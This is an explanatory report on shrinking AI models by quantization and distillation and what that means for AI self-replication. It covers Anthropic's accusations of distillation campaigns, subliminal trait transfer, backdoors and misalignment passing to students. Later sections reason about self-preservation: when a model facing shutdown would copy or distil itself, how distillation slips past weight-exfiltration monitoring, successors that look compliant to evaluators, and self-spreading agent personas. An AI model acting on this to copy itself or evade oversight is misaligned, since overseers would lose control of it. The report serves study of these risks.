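*NariQ* (Kim, 2026) has the strongest result so far. It compressed Qwen3.8-27B and tested it on long agent tasks. DeepSWE is a set of 113 software-engineering problems that take about 150 tool calls each, with a median context of 92,000 tokens. Terminal Bench is a set of command-line tasks, and AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students.

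| Bits per weight | File | DeepSWE tasks solved | Terminal Bench | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.6 GB (with vision) | 44 | 62.6 | 97.7% |
| 3.0 | 10.1 GB | 47 | 63.8 | 98.3% |
| 2.5 | 8.4 GB | 46 | 60.2 | 96.5% |
| 2.0 | 6.8 GB | 33 | 52.4 | 86.0% |

At 2.5 bits, the model roughly matched the original on tasks that take most of an hour. Other published versions of the same model at 3 bits or fewer solved at most 72% as many DeepSWE tasks as their own 16-bit baseline, in tests with a different harness. Kim rounded with the same kind of code as earlier work but changed what the method was designed to preserve. Kim took the sample data from the 16-bit model's own agent sessions, measured error only on the tokens the model had written, and gave more bits to the layers that rounding degraded most.

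These results cover one model, tested by the method's developer, with a single attempt per DeepSWE task. On the benchmark's finer score, the share of each task's tests that pass, the 2.5-bit version scored 1.5 points higher, with a standard error of 3.6, so a true loss of five points is compatible with the data. The drop at 2 bits is clear on all three tests. How much ability the model keeps at 2 bits depends partly on the sample data. An earlier 2-bit version, tuned only on coding sessions, scored 77.3% on AIME, and adding general material raised the score to 86.0%.

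### Why heavily trained small models suffer more

Training stores information in a model's weights. A large model trained on relatively little text has spare capacity, and many slightly different settings of its weights would work about as well. A small model trained on an enormous amount of text uses its weights more fully, so rounding them removes fine digits that its performance depends on.

Kumar and colleagues put this into a formula in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024). The extra loss from rounding a finished model is roughly

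extra loss ≈ C × Dᵃ ÷ Nᵇ × e^(−P/γ)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the bits per weight, and C, a, b and γ are constants fitted to experiments. More data makes the damage worse, more parameters make it milder, and each bit removed multiplies it by the same factor. The formula implies that, past some point, further training makes the quantized model worse even as the 16-bit one improves. Kumar and colleagues fitted it to models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, so its numbers may not carry over to larger ones.

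Current small models have an unfavourable ratio of training tokens to parameters. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, or some 21,000 per parameter for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion, or about 80 for each parameter in its main network. The collapse of Qwen3-1.7B under plain GPTQ fits this account, although small models might be fragile for other reasons as well. This pattern makes it harder to put a capable model on a very weak device, because the models already small enough to be candidates compress worst.

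### How low the bits can go

Each bit removed doubles the grid step, which roughly quadruples the average squared rounding error. Going from 4 bits to 2 therefore multiplies it by about sixteen.

Better codes can't shrink the weights much further without adding error. For weights that follow a bell curve, information theory sets a minimum squared error of 4⁻ᵇ at b bits per weight, as a share of the weights' variance. At 2 bits that minimum is 0.063, and Kim notes that the best existing codes already reach 0.069. Closing that gap would save about 0.07 bits per weight. Further gains have to come from deciding which errors matter, as Kim's did, or from training.

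Estimates of how much a model stores suggest a similar floor. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and found that the models could hold about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding the trained models to 8 bits didn't lower this figure, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7. In 2025, Morris and colleagues measured memorized data and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A file can't contain more information than it has bits, so a model that stores 2 bits of knowledge per parameter must lose some of it if its file averages fewer than 2 bits per parameter. Real models may not be full, and an agent can look up facts it has lost. That is probably why Kim's 2.5-bit version could still program so well, although the biography experiments suggest heavy losses even at 4 bits.

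Some developers have trained models at very low precision from the start. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T (2025) has about 2 billion parameters, nearly all of which can only be −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits each. The model roughly matched 16-bit models of its size on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, so training at this precision can achieve accuracy that rounding an already trained model can't. But Microsoft showed this only for a small model, and not on long agent tasks.

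The advertised bit width also understates the size of such models. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026) converted 82% of a model's parameters to three values and left the embeddings and output layer at 16 bits. The converted weights would take about 0.7 GB at 1.58 bits each, and the other 18% about 1.6 GB, so the "1.58-bit" model averages a little over 4 bits per parameter. Kim tried 1 bit for a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model but went back to a minimum of 2 bits for all of them.

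Large models can be compressed a little further. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores K3's experts at 2.5 bits per weight and fits the model on a single server with eight H200s, though this doesn't show that the model still works as well as before.

Going from 16 bits to 4 made models four times smaller with a modest loss of quality. A good 2.5-bit version is smaller than a 4-bit one by another factor of 1.6, and a 2-bit version would be half the size, but the losses at these levels are already obvious. Another fourfold reduction from 4 bits would leave 1 bit per weight, and rounding a finished model that far fails. Four-bit quantization is enough to move a model of about 27 billion parameters from a data-centre GPU to an ordinary gaming card. It is not nearly enough for GLM-5.2, because fitting 744 billion parameters onto a 24-GB card would leave about a quarter of a bit for each.

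## Distillation: small models trained on the output of large ones

Quantization stops working at around two bits per weight, so a model that is still too big at that point needs fewer parameters. Distillation trains a smaller model on the large model's output to pass on its skills. This can reduce size far more than quantization does, but the smaller model's strengths and gaps differ from the large model's.

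### DeepSeek's six students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, along with six much smaller student models. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek made the students by further training existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 samples generated by R1. DeepSeek did not train the students with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and learns from a score, although it expected RL to improve them further.

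The table gives percentage scores on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The file sizes are calculated from the parameter counts.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion | 336 GB | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 35 GB | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
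| Qwen student | 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 4 GB | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | not public | not public | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 14-billion-parameter student reached 87% of R1's AIME score with about 2% of its parameters. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but well below it on science and programming.

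Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5-32B at 47% on GPQA Diamond and DeepSeek's student of the same size at 62%. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, the score rose only from 70% to 74%. Qwen2.5-32B had already copied itself in seven of ten trials at Fudan, so DeepSeek was adding reasoning skill to a model that could replicate when someone supplied the machine. Scores for the same model can differ between sources. For example, Epoch AI lists DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student at 48% on GPQA Diamond, 11 points below DeepSeek's own figure.

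Four months later, DeepSeek repeated the distillation with a newer R1 as the teacher and a newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. According to Epoch AI, the new student scored 61% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro, about the same as the earlier 32-billion-parameter student. Quantized to 4 bits, the new student takes up about 4 GB.

Comparable small models of 2026 include Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, which Jang and colleagues tested as customer-service agents. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google used distillation in the initial training of earlier Gemma models. Anthropic, a rival of Alibaba, alleges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.6 partly on the answers of Anthropic's model Claude, without permission. Neither source shows how much of the newer models' ability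 comes from distillation.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The original method matches probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The training program compares the teacher's probabilities, p, with the student's, q, and adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ p(token) × ln q(token)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose a sentence begins "The file is on the", and the teacher gives "server" 0.70, "disk" 0.25 and "moon" 0.05, while the student gives them 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The loss is 0.90. It would fall to its minimum, 0.75, if the student matched the teacher exactly. In ordinary training, the program knows only which word came next in the text. If that was "server", it pushes the student towards 100% for "server" and treats "disk" and "moon" as equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities carry more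 information per token, because they also show which wrong answers are nearly right.

Many versions of this loss divide the models' raw scores by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and gives unlikely tokens more influence. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged.

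A simpler method is to train the student on text the teacher has written, as DeepSeek did. The loss is the same as for training on human-written answers. The student gets less information per token than it would from the teacher's full set of probabilities, but the trainer needs only the text. This makes the method usable with closed models, since the companies that sell access to them usually don't return the full set of probabilities.

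Both methods have a weakness on long tasks because the student trains on the teacher's steps and rarely sees the situations its own mistakes lead to. In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student attempts the task and the teacher assigns probabilities for the next token at each point in the attempt. Training applies the same loss to these probabilities, so the student learns how the teacher would continue from where the student ended up. For an agent that has to recover from failed commands, this correction probably helps more than another perfect example.

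A teacher model that returns only text can still correct a student, though more crudely, by grading whole answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which let the grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### When the teacher is far larger than the student

Improving the teacher can make the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. As they improved the teacher, the student's loss first fell, then levelled off and eventually rose. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Past some point, the teacher's predictions were so hard to imitate that the student no longer benefited from the improvement.

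*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that each student size has one best teacher size. Busbridge and colleagues later found that the deciding factor was how much more the teacher can learn than the student, rather than the teacher's size. A teacher's parameter count and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time could be as hard for the student to imitate as a large one trained briefly.

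This suggests that a student of 27 billion parameters may learn better from a moderately capable teacher than from a frontier model of perhaps 5 trillion. But the experiments used far smaller models, and their students were trained from scratch on the teacher's probabilities. DeepSeek's smallest student improved a great deal even though its teacher had nearly 450 times as many parameters. That student was already pretrained, and it learned from written solutions, which are easier to copy than a full set of probabilities for every token. The capacity gap therefore looks like a reason to choose teachers carefully, but only a weak barrier to distilling frontier models.

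The same study puts a limit on what distillation can achieve at all. For ordinary training, a model's loss follows

L = E + (A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ)ᶜ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, E the error that no model can remove, and the rest are constants fitted to experiments. More data shrinks the second term in the brackets, but the first depends only on the model's size, so a small model has a floor it cannot train its way past. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation does not lower that floor. Given enough data and computing power, ordinary training did at least as well.

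Distillation gets a student towards the floor more cheaply if the student's training budget stays below a threshold that grows with the student's size, and if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Someone who downloads an open-weight teacher, or pays for access to a closed one, meets the second condition because another company has already paid to train the teacher.

### How far one gaming card trails the frontier

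Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models able to run on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, for example, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond and 84% on MMLU-Pro. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that the South Korean company LG released seven months later, scored 74% and 82%.

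The estimate also relies on quantization. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB at 16 bits, twice the memory of an RTX 5090, so it fits only when quantized. Any performance lost to quantization adds to the lag.

Epoch AI's single-card data end in August 2025, and its newer figures cover open-weight models of every size. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined capability index, a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. A model that fits on a gaming card can't be ahead of the best open model of any size, so its lag in 2026 is at least four months. The actual lag is probably well above that, because some of the leading open models are very large, such as the 1,561-GB Kimi K3.

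### Exams and long tasks

These lag estimates come mostly from tests with short, checkable answers. A model that copies itself must instead issue dozens of commands, read the results and recover from errors. Several pieces of evidence suggest that small and open models are further behind on such work.

Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so their lag in real use may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. If the same factor applied to gaming cards,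 Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months would become roughly one to two years.

R1 also shows the difference between the two kinds of test. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it could not use tools such as search engines, and that it was hardly better than DeepSeek's previous model at software engineering because long evaluations had made large-scale RL on those tasks too slow. The models distilled from R1 therefore learned from a teacher that did very well on exams but was mediocre as an agent. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) even claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

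Those two are data-centre models, but smaller models have improved too. In Kim's tests, a 27-billion-parameter model solved over a third of a set of long software problems. The lag is therefore probably longer on agent work than on exams, but small models can still do some multi-step tasks.

### Capability per parameter

The lag compares small models with large ones at a given moment. Another measure of the trend is how quickly the parameter count needed for a fixed level of performance falls. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), from a group at Tsinghua University, defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. A model with 10 billion parameters that performs like a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

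The group fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density reached by a given date:

ln(highest density) = A × time + B

A straight line on this scale means a constant doubling time, ln 2 ÷ A. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that density doubled about every 3.3 months across 29 open base models. At that rate, density would rise about twelvefold in a year, and a model of a little over 2 billion parameters could match a 27-billion-parameter model from twelve months earlier.

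That extrapolation overestimates progress in at least one area, factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts were stored in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, models of a fixed size would have gained about 15 percentage points a year. The measured gain was about a tenth of that, too small to distinguish from zero. The paper accepts that reasoning ability per parameter has doubled about every 3.5 months, and attributes this to better use of the parameters that handle language and procedures.

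The finding agrees with estimates that a model can store only a few bits of information per parameter. A small model can learn to work through problems better, but it can't store a large model's knowledge. This only weakly limits self-replication, because an agent can look facts up, and the skills it needs most (planning, writing commands and correcting errors) are the kind that have improved fastest.

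### How much of the improvement is distillation

*Densing Law of LLMs* credits rising density to better data, algorithms and architecture. Distillation is only one of several ways small models have improved, and its effect is hard to isolate because developers combine it with the others.

DeepSeek ran the most direct comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning (RL). It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with RL alone for more than 10,000 steps on problems in mathematics, programming and science. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. A model of the same size distilled from R1, without RL, scored 72.6% and 57.2%. Distillation was also cheaper, but only if the cost of first training R1, the teacher, is excluded. Guo and colleagues add that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more RL.

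RL alone can improve small models too. DeepSeek applied it to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024, which it chose because a model that old could not have learned from the output of the first reasoning models. After RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

The worry behind that choice of date applies to better data in general. Guo and colleagues found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages that DeepSeek collected for training. A developer that trains on the public web therefore does some distillation by accident, so better data and distillation are no longer fully separate causes.

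A mixture-of-experts architecture can also make a model faster. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has this architecture, scores 62% on GPQA Diamond, the same as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. It uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it can run about ten times faster than the student in nearly the same amount of memory.

Without distillation, small models would still improve, but at greater cost and probably more slowly. Restricting distillation could delay when a capable model can run on a gaming graphics card, but the floor in the scaling formula is the same with or without a teacher model.

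### Harvesting another company's model

Most distillation is legitimate, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. In 2026 Anthropic published a series of accusations that Chinese companies were secretly distilling Claude, in violation of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on use from China.

Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made more than 16 million exchanges (requests with their answers) with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. They concentrated on reasoning, programming and tool use, skills that also make a model useful as an agent. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

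In June Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. According to Lawfare, the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September Anthropic had accused seven companies and given counts for five of them. Because the counts cover different periods, the last column shows daily averages calculated from Anthropic's totals.

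| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

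The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and returned the answers as if they came from its Kimi models.

Alibaba's total is nearly 190 times the number of samples DeepSeek used for its six student models, but not every exchange would have become a training example. Some of the traffic was grading, data cleaning and ordinary programming work, and the companies would have discarded some answers. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures and has not shown how much any accused company's model improved.

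Anthropic based its attributions on request metadata, internet addresses and other account records that outsiders cannot inspect. It also has an interest in the outcome, as a competitor and as a supporter of export controls on chips. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) backs its main claim, naming six companies and calling distillation the core of their development strategy. However, the advisory contains careless errors. It lists Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the US models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and an older model, V3, but those two came out in July and August 2025, months after R1.

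The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, as saying that distillation is a standard technique and that the accusations aim to hold back China's AI industry. Before Anthropic's reports, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek wrote that the company did not intentionally add OpenAI's output to the final phase of the base model's initial training. That statement does not cover later training or Claude. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral position but is not evidence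 about whether the harvesting took place.

Anthropic's countermeasures fall into three groups:

- It looks for coordinated accounts and unusual patterns of requests, blocks them, and shares what it finds with other companies and the authorities.
- It checks the identity of suspicious users and bans those who fail.
- It makes the answers less useful for training. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and newer models restrict changes to the earlier parts of a conversation.

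The US agencies go further and suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. An honest customer wrongly flagged as a distiller would then get worse answers without warning.

So far these measures seem to have hindered the practice more than stopped it. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to another. Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's best-protected public model, Fable, but switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. The counts Anthropic published in September were also far higher than those in February, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

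### Capability leaves, the weights stay

Companies protect their weights with restricted access, monitoring and limits on outgoing data. Distillation avoids all of these protections because it uses the answers that the company already provides to customers. If each of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples were as long as R1's average reasoning on a competition problem, about 8,800 tokens, the whole set would be 7 billion tokens, or about 28 GB of text, compared with 1,342 GB for R1's weights at 16 bits. Monitoring for a huge file leaving a data centre would miss this text because it leaves in hundreds of thousands of separate replies.

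A closed model's skill can pass to a model small enough for a gaming card in two steps, first into a large open model and from there into the small one. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, partly on answers from Claude Fable 5. K3's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can use it as a teacher outside Anthropic's safeguards. They can also read K3's full probabilities, which Anthropic does not sell for its own models.

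Distillation is less convenient for a model trying to copy itself covertly than for a company. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass of 7 billion tokens through a 32-billion-parameter student needs about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations. That is tiny compared with the computation used in frontier training or specified in laws about it, but it would still keep a single data-centre GPU busy for more than a month. The model would also need a student to start from, a way to store its answers, and someone or something to run the training unnoticed. The resulting smaller model would have many of the original's skills but might not share its aims.

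## Whether a compressed model keeps the original's behaviour and aims

If a model copied itself on its own initiative to keep pursuing some aim, a copy with the same skills but a different aim would be of little use to it. Someone launching a worm could use any model capable of the job.

Whether a smaller model counts as a copy depends on what has to stay the same. A quantized model keeps the original's weights in rounded form, while a distilled student resembles its teacher only as far as training has made it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) does not try to settle whether a changed system is still the same system. Salib argues that what matters to the original AI is that the new version may not share its goals, whether the AI builds a successor or modifies itself. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights, so researchers measure its behaviour.

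### Refusals after quantization

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and refusals are easy to count. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit versions. Two of them changed, in opposite directions:

- Qwen2.5-3B became easier to push into harmful answers. When the test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.
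- Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. It complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around safety training), down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have done this by shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise. On average, these versions behaved almost like the original. Reversing the sign of every real error reversed the shift in refusals. The effect therefore depends on which way each weight is rounded, and two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently. A common 4-bit format from the program llama.cpp did not significantly change either model's refusals.

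Even a very close copy answers some prompts differently from the original. At 8 bits, the overall rates stayed about the same, but the verdict changed on 3 to 10% of prompts.

The damage may be much greater at very low precision. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the key-value cache but not the weights. Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 73.1% at 4 bits and 71.6% at 3 bits, but only 13.4% at 2 bits. Rounding the weights may not have the same effect, though the pattern resembles the loss of ability at 2 bits.

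Refusal rates are weak evidence of a model's honesty or of what it pursues over a long task. The closest evidence on agent work is Jang and colleagues' test, in which 4-bit quantization mainly worsened an existing weakness.

### Knowledge that rounding brings back

Developers sometimes train a model to forget something, such as the text of a book or hazardous technical knowledge. Quantization can undo this "unlearning". *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) describes a test in which a model retained 13% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning, but about 89% once the researchers quantized it.

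*QUAIL* (2026) explains why. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, and if the change is smaller than half a grid step, the old and new values often round to the same number. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.10 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.33 to 0.31. Both values round to 0.30, so the change disappears. If this happens to enough weights, quantizing the model after unlearning gives almost the same result as quantizing it before.

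A compressed copy can therefore resemble an earlier version of the model more than the version that made the copy. In principle, rounding could also erase light safety training, although the modest shifts in Kaya's tests suggest refusals mostly survive at 4 bits. *KUDA* (2026) describes a more robust unlearning method, whose effects largely survive quantization to 8 and 4 bits.

### Traits passed on through numbers

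A distilled student can pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
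3. They train a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student, in many different wordings, to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, but how often depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues used about 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student's answer was "cat" 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on to the weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and 3% of the time when they trained all the weights.

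Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the trait also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the 8.9% baseline. They concluded that the effect was fragile and specific to LoRA. Feng and colleagues later showed that training all the weights can also transmit the trait, given far more data. The effect is real, but its strength in one experiment does not reliably predict its strength in another.

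Cloud and colleagues also ran two controls, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarize in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. In the first, they shuffled the numbers across all the answers, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order. This sharply reduced the transfer, so the transfer did not depend only on which numbers the teacher used most. In the second, they found no transfer between models with different starting weights. Their explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other on any task tends to make it more like the other in general.

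### When the student starts from a different model

That second control is the important one for compression, because a student with 27 billion parameters can't have the same starting weights as a teacher with a trillion.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters in small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. For each condition, they trained many students on number lists, along with control students whose teachers had no added preference. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and how large the increase was in those cases.

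| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

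Every condition beat chance, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. But without one, the effect was usually tiny.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism. An instruction such as "you love owls" acts roughly like adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity, and the student learns to reproduce that pattern. If this is right, transfer should be weaker between models that have different internal representations, because the same pattern would not mean the same thing in both.

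On-policy distillation transferred preferences between models more reliably. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this transfer was hardly subliminal, because the training signal included the teacher's raised probabilities for animal names. In a related test, removing those names from the signal eliminated almost all the transfer from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one. Compression requires transfer from a larger model to a smaller one, but the smallest model acquired little from larger Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The models tested were very small and the preferences trivial, so larger models with stronger traits could behave differently.

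### Harmful traits and hidden ones

More serious traits can also pass to a student. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful responses, such as bad medical advice. These teachers gave misaligned (unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful) answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The researchers then had the teachers answer harmless prompts and removed any misaligned answers. Students trained on the remaining answers were misaligned 57.6% of the time, or 71.5% if they also learned from the teachers' full probabilities. When the training material was mathematics problems, the figures fell to 25.6% and 31.8%.

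The teacher and student started from the same weights in all these tests, so the results apply better to a successor of the same size than to a smaller one.

Behaviour that a model shows only in rare circumstances may not pass to the student model at all. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers tried to distil a model with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The trigger never came up during distillation, and the student did not acquire the backdoor. A model that concealed its aims during distillation might therefore not pass them on.

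*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that aligned models of up to 32 billion parameters could become misaligned after repeated training that began with their own safe outputs. Successors made by repeated distillation could therefore drift from the original's aims even if they all stayed the same size.

### Whether a model would accept a distilled successor

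If a model did have aims of its own, this evidence would give it a reason to avoid distilling itself. Salib makes the general argument about AIs that build more capable successors. An AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, because bending earned the reward. A successor trained with the same reward might discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting instead, which would make it a failure by the first AI's standards. The first AI would face the same alignment problem that humans face with AI, because it could not simply hand over its real goal. Learned goals are spread across billions of parameters in a form nobody can read.

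Quantization avoids most of this problem because it rounds the model's existing weights and doesn't train new goals into it. But even an exact copy might be a threat to the original. Salib points out that if an AI's goal is to maximize the amount of metal that it bends itself, a copy with the same goal would compete with it for metal.

The argument is weaker for distilled students because they are usually less capable than the original and could do less to oppose it. A model that expected to be shut down might also prefer a rough copy to none. Let p be the chance that the student shares the original's aims, V the value to the original if it does, and H the harm if it doesn't. Distilling is then worthwhile if

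p × V > (1 − p) × H

If the harm would be as large as the value, p has to be above 50%. If a weak student could do only a tenth as much harm, p only has to be above about 9%. A commenter in a forum thread started by truepath writes that extending one's own abilities may be much easier to do safely than creating a new kind of mind. That seems truer of a quantized copy than of a student built on another company's base model.

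A model might also never consider the problem. Salib's argument requires an AI that understands its own goals and the danger of a successor with different ones. The models that copied themselves at Fudan did not need that understanding to do so. Caution in most AIs would not be enough either, because if 99 out of 100 refused to build a successor, the hundredth still could. Salib replies that AIs may be better than humans at cooperating to avoid building one.

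There is little direct evidence on what models would do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which a model can choose to align its successor with its own values while making the successor look compliant to evaluators. A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of what it would do with real access to a training system.

### Personas that move without any weights

An AI agent can also spread without copying a model. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, stores an agent's personality, instructions and notes in text files and sends its requests to whichever language model the user chooses. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the total size of the files that make one agent distinctive as about 50 kilobytes. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter is about 270,000 times larger. To replicate, such an agent has to copy its files to another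 server and start the program there.

*Personality Self-Replicators* treats this as a separate threat that is likely to arrive sooner than weight-copying but do less harm, more like a computer virus than a rogue frontier model. The defences also differ. Companies that host servers or sell access to models can cut the agent off, and payment services can block its money. But agents can edit their own files, so the versions that spread best could become more common.

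Compression weakens the model companies' control, because an agent that can run on a small open-weight model doesn't need their services. When *Personality Self-Replicators* appeared in March 2026, only the most sophisticated models could sustain a long-running agent. Kim's results with a compressed 27-billion-parameter model suggest that this is changing.

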